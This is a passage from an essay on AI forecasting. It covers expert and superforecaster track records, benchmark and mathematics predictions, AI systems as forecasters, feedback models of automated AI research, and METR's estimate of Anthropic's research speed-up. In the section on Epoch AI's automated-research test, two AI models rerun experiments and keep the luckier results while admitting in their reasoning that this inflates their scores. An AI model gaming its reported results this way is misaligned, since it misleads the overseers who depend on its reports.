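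The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on these climate questions. Experts may expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules scored well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

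Taking the median forecast reduces only the errors that people do not share. Suppose everyone makes the same error of 1, and each person also makes a separate error of about 2. A typical individual is off by √(1² + 2²) = 2.2. Averaging 100 people shrinks the separate errors to about 0.2, so the average is off by √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02, and asking another thousand people would barely improve it. In 2022 almost everyone erred in the same direction about AI, and no method of averaging could have fixed that.

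The tournament also gives little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

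### Forecasts since 2022

Forecasters had underestimated AI test scores before. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, had commissioned an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the actual scores were far out in the upper tail of what forecasters thought possible. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Benchmark scores improved faster than the crowd had forecast, but computing power and economic indicators grew more slowly.

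A survey for 2025 went much better. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so the table uses the scores after that announcement. The results come from Epoch AI.

| Test | Score at the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
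|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, compared with 30 points for a forecast of no change. The FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive because the test was so new that there was hardly a trend to extend. The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI found from the written explanations that some respondents had not extrapolated the test's past scores, while others expected companies not to publish high scores, to avoid drawing attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

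The respondents were not typical experts. Most found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That belief does not explain their accuracy, since respondents who expected such machines later did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about test scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so they were also extending too low a growth rate.

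Respondents also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, respectively, that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for autonomous behaviour. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when about 0.6% did.

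The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it says has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, provides a longer record. Todd (2026), a panel member, compared many of the panel's forecasts with events in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

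Todd thinks AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. That is a better record than their reputation suggests, but it depends on which statements are counted. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that expected much faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

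Todd is not a neutral judge, since Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but the review covers Todd's own misses in detail. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated gains on tests as percentage points, when a log-odds scale would have predicted much larger gains. Both mistakes were failures to extrapolate properly, and the forecasts improved after Todd corrected these mistakes.

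Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. As of October 2026, Todd found none. A forecast of "no change" would have been right too, so this doesn't demonstrate much skill. Still, anyone who assumed that a doubling of test scores would soon show up in national statistics could easily have got this wrong.

AI seems unusual in this respect. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Across the 12 domains, events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

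### Mathematics as a test case

Forecasts about AI in mathematics cover tasks from school competitions to problems that had been open for more than a century, and many of the outcomes are now known.

| Question | Who answered, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
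| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Date when AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem during 2026 | Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% | Happened in September |

The 2054 date is the median from an AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Earlier forecasts from their field were no more accurate. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 medians as 22 years until AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and 27 years until it could solve a problem of Millennium difficulty. In September 2026, 21 months after the later survey, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes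 equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasters who had seen much more of AI's progress were also badly wrong. The 5% in the table, from Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is close to the base rate of about 3.4% a year since the prizes began. The forecasters had apparently raised the base rate only a little to allow for AI. Todd had given 7% for the period up to December 2027.

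There was a serious argument for these low numbers. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd thought there might be a wide gap between solving them and having new insights. Many important problems might need ideas that nobody could learn from existing proofs. But the argument gave no way to estimate the gap, and AI crossed it within months of doing well on the test.

A few people did expect this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Others expected it too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a failed forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Someone who gave 60% for both 2025 and 2026 would have a better average Brier score (0.26) than someone who gave 5% both times (0.45). But two questions are far too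 few to show that routinely forecasting 60% is wise.

Some forecasts underestimated AI progress partly because of the conditions attached to the question. In June 2026, 17 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). The question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Publication could come long after the mathematics is finished, but hardly nine years.

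### What extrapolation would have said

Forecasters can extend the trend in FrontierMath scores. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The table shows what it would be nine months later if its log-odds kept growing at the same rate, measured from either just before or just after o3's announcement to the end of 2025.

| Start of the trend | Gain in log-odds per year | Forecast for September 2026 |
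|---|---|---|
| 2% in late November 2024 | 3.2 | 89% |
| 24% in late December 2024 | 0.8 | 55% |
| No trend, score stays the same | 0 | 41% |

The actual score was 94%. Both trend forecasts were closer than "no change", but they differ by 34 points because of a single month of data. Choosing between them required judgment, mainly about whether gains like o3's would continue. In August 2025 Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Comparing his forecast with the trend forecasts is a little unfair, since they use four more months of results.

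The Millennium problems had no score to extrapolate. A forecaster could instead have extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed how long such a proof would take one person. If it would take 10,000 to 100,000 hours, or 5 to 50 working years, horizons would have to double 13 to 17 times from about one hour in early 2025. If they doubled every seven months, they would reach that length between late 2032 and late 2034. If they doubled every four months, the pace METR had suggested for 2024, they would reach it in 2029 or 2030.

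Those dates are three to eight years too late, but the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. The method looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time, because in early 2025 there was little evidence that a trend in software tasks would carry over to research mathematics. Solving one Millennium problem also takes only one success among many attempts, not a 50% success rate, so even a correct trend should have given too late a date.

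### How wording changes the answer

Surveys measure researchers' opinions less precisely than a single median date suggests. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, the median date for automating every task was 2047, while the median date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date when machines could do every occupation should be no later than the date when they could do every task. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. But under the survey's definition, as VentureBeat describes it, an occupation only has to be automatable, even if no one automates it. People probably imagine something different when they think about "every task" than when they think about surgeons and plumbers.

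Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a milestone, and asked others for the probability of reaching it within a given number of years. Respondents given fixed years tend to predict later dates. Someone who would casually answer "50% in 30 years" may hesitate to give 30 years a 50% chance when the form also asks about 10 and 20 years.

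Analysts then turn the answers into one curve by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's three answers and combining the distributions, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Both steps involve choices. The fitted curve also fills in dates that the respondent never considered, which matters a great deal when the median is 93 years away. Adamczewski's pooled result is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline date of 2047, taken alone, would suggest a chance of about 50% by 2048.

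Even forecasting specialists can misread a panel's answers. LEAP's panellists estimated what share of them would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as the probability of that scenario. They changed the report after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

Real changes of opinion can look small compared with these effects. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had already given even odds for roughly 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked 296 researchers in 2019 when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks.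 Separate surveys use different people and definitions, so a line through their medians would mean very little. The 2019 survey did recontact people surveyed in 2016, which is a better way to find out whether opinions have changed.

Researchers' forecasts of narrower milestones have been more accurate than their forecast of when AI would solve great mathematical problems. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared 352 AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 with later events and judged them about right overall. Those forecasts were about specific abilities, such as writing school essays, and the outcomes were only a few years away.

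### Old predictions of human-level AI

We can also judge experts by their past predictions. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

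Armstrong and Sotala's study can't support the claim that experts know nothing about AI timelines, though people still cite it as proof. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that its comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study also used whatever predictions its compilers could find in print, and people with a bold date are more likely to publish one than people who are unsure.

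The comparison with failed predictions is also skewed, because by 2012 a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it gave a date within 22 years. A prediction of 2060 was still open. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be short ones, and it isn't surprising that they cluster around similar intervals. That leaves the study's reasonable warning about "20 years away", an interval long enough for a speaker to avoid being tested soon and short enough to be interesting.

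### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer forecasting questions themselves, and predicting how fast they would improve was another test of people against a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters from 2024. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Models were improving by 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap of 0.020 in 15 months. This straight-line forecast had models matching the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

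Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP asked a similar question early in 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The trend line was clearly the better guide, although 2028 could still be right on the question's exact wording, because parity is slightly less than beating the benchmark. Superforecasters, who usually expect the slowest AI progress, came closest of the three groups. It probably helped that the question was about their own work.

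A trend line would also have failed on results from Metaculus, a website that regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie. The scores for the four quarters to mid-2025 were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through them reaches about −34 by summer 2026. The actual scores were −1.25 in spring and −0.26 in summer, a statistical tie.

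The early scores were too noisy to extrapolate. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives 95% intervals of roughly nine to ten points either side, so the apparent decline could easily have been chance. The scores also came from a changing set of questions and opponents. Even Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who knows the field well, believed in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now considers AI systems close to human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he also works with Preseen, a company that builds them.

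Specialised forecasting systems are ahead of general models. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, Preseen's specialised system came third, while a version of Claude with access to news ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind. In the summer comparison between professionals and bots, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

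Critics doubt how much independent judgment ForecastBench measures. On some questions, systems see the current prediction-market price, and a system that copies it will score well. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that many of the market questions are about sports results or temperatures, where plenty of data exist. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Still, copying is a fair concern, and it matters most for questions that no market has priced.

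Long-range questions about AI are mostly of that kind, and AI forecasters have shown the same weakness on them as people. They were among the forecasters who gave a 5% chance to a Millennium problem being solved in 2026. Alexander also reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident, than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now testing this with the strategy game Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened.

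## Can simulation show whether AI will speed up its own development?

To estimate how fast AI would improve if machines did the research, people have to write equations for how research produces progress and simulate the result, because nobody can rerun the history of AI to find out. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's pilot survey on the subject, notes that in some of these models automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

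Extending a trend line can't show whether AI will speed up its own development, because the trend measures how fast AI improves when people do the research. Until recently people did nearly all of it, and the amount depended on hiring and computing power. Once AI does the research, the amount depends on how good the AI is, which depends on the research already done.

### The simplest feedback model

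Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed number of chips. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. The model's first assumption is

A = E^r

Here r measures how much progress research effort produces. The second assumption is that AI does all the research, so the effort added each month is proportional to A.

To double A, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI is now twice as good, so effort accumulates twice as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That is 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7, and 0.79 times as long if r is 1.5. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

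| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth | 29.3 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth | 39.4 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| First ten together | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

With r at 1.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 4.8 years. That is physically impossible, so the equation must fail at some point before then, but we can't tell from it when.

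A low r does not rule out a burst of fast progress. Suppose r is 0.7, but the switch to AI researchers multiplies research effort by ten overnight. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each doubling after that takes longer than the one before, but software still improves 256-fold in under three years before a doubling again takes more than a year. People often confuse whether automation makes progress faster with whether progress then keeps accelerating.

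The past provides some evidence about r. If software doubled in a year while cumulative effort grew 1.6-fold, r was about 1.5. If effort grew 2.7-fold, r was about 0.7. But "effort" has no agreed unit, and counting staff can give a very different growth rate from counting the chips they use. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 40% less time.

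### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas on. A common way to include this is

effort per month = A^s × C^(1 − s)

where C is the computing power available for research and s is the weight on labour, human or AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt in which s is 0.55. If C stays fixed, a doubling of A now raises effort by only 2^s, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last. For r = 1.5 that is 1.08, and the runaway case has become one in which progress gradually slows. For r = 0.7 it is 1.84. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if r × s is above 1, which here requires an r above 1.8.

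In practice C grows too. When r × s is below 1, software eventually grows steadily, doubling r(1 − s) ÷ (1 − rs) times for each doubling of computing power. If research compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported for total capacity, software would improve 1.6-fold a year with r at 0.7 and 40-fold with r at 1.5. Both values are well inside Davidson and Houlden's range.

The bottleneck could also be more severe than this formula allows. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Effort would reach a limit, and the loop would fade however large r was.

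### Four models, 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, had no feedback loop, because it assumed that algorithms would keep improving at a fixed rate no matter who did the research. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and used biology to make rough estimates. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. All the brains in evolutionary history together might have performed 10^41. Cotra weighted six anchors of this kind, projected how much computation developers could afford, and got a median date of around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. The two anchors above differ by 17 orders of magnitude, a gap that training runs would take 28 years to cross if they grew fourfold a year.

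Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the idea of a computing requirement and added the feedback loop. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including some in chip design and AI research, which brings forward the date when it can do the rest. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. The central estimate was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance of less than one year and a one in five chance of more than ten. The result depends heavily on how much more "effective compute" the last tasks need than the first 20%. Nobody had measured this gap, but Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without any feedback, crossing that gap would take four years, while a gap of 100 times would take two.

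Epoch AI's GATE (2025) simulates AI as part of the whole economy. Investors spend money on chips and research, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. In the default version, investors foresee this and immediately put trillions of dollars a year into AI, far more than real investors were spending. Either they were missing an enormous opportunity or the default version leaves out whatever held them back. Epoch AI offers optional settings for some possible constraints, such as investors' uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers to new jobs. GATE is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions imply explosive growth than for predicting when it will happen.

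The AI Futures Project released the first version of its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because AI may automate coding well before research taste. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than that of the group's previous model, mainly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The group revised its forecasts every few months during 2026, and in November it moved them sharply earlier.

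Because the inputs are so uncertain, the models' outputs are best read as ranges. Using the values of r given above, Davidson and Houlden found about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge such models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling. One pseudonymous critic had already done some of this.

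### The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier model that accompanied the group's *AI 2027* scenario. The earlier model forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers, partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of it.

titotal's main target was the "superexponential" version, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, the third 4.05, and all of them together take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts.

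| Starting horizon | Time to 1,000 hours, every doubling 5 months | Time to 1,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 months | 33 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 100 months | 44 months |

Lowering the starting point a thousandfold delays the date by four years in the ordinary exponential and by 11 months in the superexponential. The forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the forecasters chose by judgment, rather than on METR's measurements. titotal also showed that several quite different accounts would fit the same few data points, and that the model's curve matched earlier data badly when extended backwards. A chart the group had shared also did not show the curve the model used, titotal found.

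Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged and corrected several of these errors but defended the superexponential shape. Lifland argued that people who can do a one-year project can generally do a two-year one, so going from one year to two should be easier for an AI than going from one minute to two, and that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Lifland also said the published forecasts were overall judgments informed by the models.

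Both points are reasonable, but the second removes much of the reason to run a simulation. If the forecasters would have believed roughly the same date without the model, its output adds little evidence. A forecast isn't based on its data if changing the data by a factor of a thousand barely moves it. Anyone can easily check other models for this problem with titotal's test of absurd inputs.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

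Until 2026, researchers had almost no evidence to test these models against, because AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure the effect. METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

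For feedback models, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, though it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. Readers largely have to trust METR on this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. However, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

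### What a doubling implies about the loop

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth has not accelerated, and partly from better software. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast. Better software requires labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments grows only as before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

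Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's ten. This agreement is limited evidence, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging its help. The calculation is also sensitive to s. A 2.5-fold speed-up in software requires 5.3 times the labour if s is 0.55, and 21 times if s is 0.3.

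Tadepalli disputes the assumption about computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. In the same example of a 2.5-fold speed-up with s at 0.55, if research compute had also risen to 2.5 times its expected level, 2.5 times the labour would be enough, and the extra chips would account for 45% of the speed-up. With this adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. Knowing how much compute Anthropic uses for research, separately from training its main models, would largely settle the disagreement.

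Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links, which closely match the assumptions of the simple model. The first is how much extra research labour a more capable AI provides. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because two years' worth of progress on the index apparently produced a very large increase in labour. The second is how much the extra labour helps when computing power is limited (s). Davidson's view of this has changed only a little, because METR's finding counts against the extreme view that labour barely matters without more chips, but not against the view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third is how much capability a given amount of effort buys (r), which Davidson has revised upward only a little.

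Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but that "it could still go either way", which seems right. A doubled pace shows that AI has greatly increased research effort, as in the example where effort rose tenfold overnight. But the pace could double with r at 0.7 or at 1.5, and the difference would appear only in later progress.

### How forecasters responded

METR's estimate was far above what the AI Futures Model had forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (80% of METR's extra 90% is about 70%). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

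They responded by using several methods to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" from scratch. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
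| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the extra speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

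The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they all rely on the same year of progress at one company, and several use figures from Anthropic that outsiders cannot check. In the last row, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures in the most aggressive version pass the filter, and they are the ones with the most unusual combinations of settings. If the model's forecast was wrong because its equations are wrong, these futures may be no more accurate than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later again.

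Other forecasters' estimates had also been too low. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, who made only a minor update. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and both it and OpenAI had been describing faster research for some time. In this case, believing the companies would have given a better forecast than the most detailed simulation available.

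### Epoch AI's test of automated research

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a test in which AI did very poorly at research. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. It then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. An AI trained with this method teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

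On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments and kept the luckier results, although both acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even with a useless method, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Someone therefore has to check everything such a model reports, which reduces the time it saves.

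Two newer models had probably learned about the human method during training but still fell short of it, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results.

This was one task, and Anthropic uses stronger models internally than the ones Epoch AI tested in the main experiment. Still, the result is consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. AI can greatly speed up a research team by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction and catch the mistakes. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. The simple feedback model assumes that people no longer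 have to do any of the work. Epoch AI's test is some evidence that they still did in the autumn of 2026. The group plans to repeat the test, which would give forecasters a trend in the part of research that time horizons measure worst.

### An older simulation of feedback: *The Limits to Growth*

No model of AI research is old enough to have much of a track record. The best-known simulation with a long one is World3, which Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT described in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources through dozens of feedback loops. In the "standard run", growth continued into the early twenty-first century. Then extracting the remaining resources took so much capital that industry and food production collapsed, and population followed. The researchers presented this as a pattern of behaviour and did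 not claim to predict exact dates.

The standard run assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Critics often attacked that figure, but doubling it adds only 16 years if use grows 4% a year: a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76. The assumption about technology mattered far more because, like titotal's 10%, small yearly improvements compound. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex added steady improvements of a per cent or two a year in resource use and pollution control, and the simulated collapse no longer occurred.

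In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found that 30 years of observed data followed World3's standard run more closely than two more optimistic runs. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four runs. The two that fitted best were one with double the resources, which ended in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ended in a much milder decline.

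World3, a model from 1972, therefore projected growth well for half a century, but a trend line could have done so too. The model's runs separate clearly only after about 2020, when the feedback that is supposed to end growth takes over, so a good fit up to then couldn't show whether collapse was coming.

Simulations of AI development could be tested much sooner. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of software took a year, the second would take 16 months with r at 0.7 and under 10 months with r at 1.5. Two well-measured doublings might be enough to distinguish these cases. But Anthropic's current data come from a period when people, chips and AI were all contributing more each month, and the data fit either value until outsiders can separate the three contributions.

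## What can scenario planning do that forecasts cannot?

Two more doublings of AI software might show whether automated research keeps accelerating, but governments have to set budgets and train staff before then. Scenario planning lets them start with the decision they face, rather than the probability of each future, and look for a plan that would do tolerably well in several of those futures.

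In *Scenarios*, an account of how he ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to rely on forecasts, which then fail when something large changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

### The method, step by step

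Suppose a government is deciding how large a retraining scheme to set up for people who lose their jobs to AI. Planners begin with that decision because it determines which uncertainties matter. Here they would focus on how fast employers adopt AI and could largely ignore its ability to prove theorems.

Next they separate what is uncertain from what is already settled. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, after heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. The number of workers in their fifties in 2030 is almost as certain, but AI's abilities by then are much less certain.

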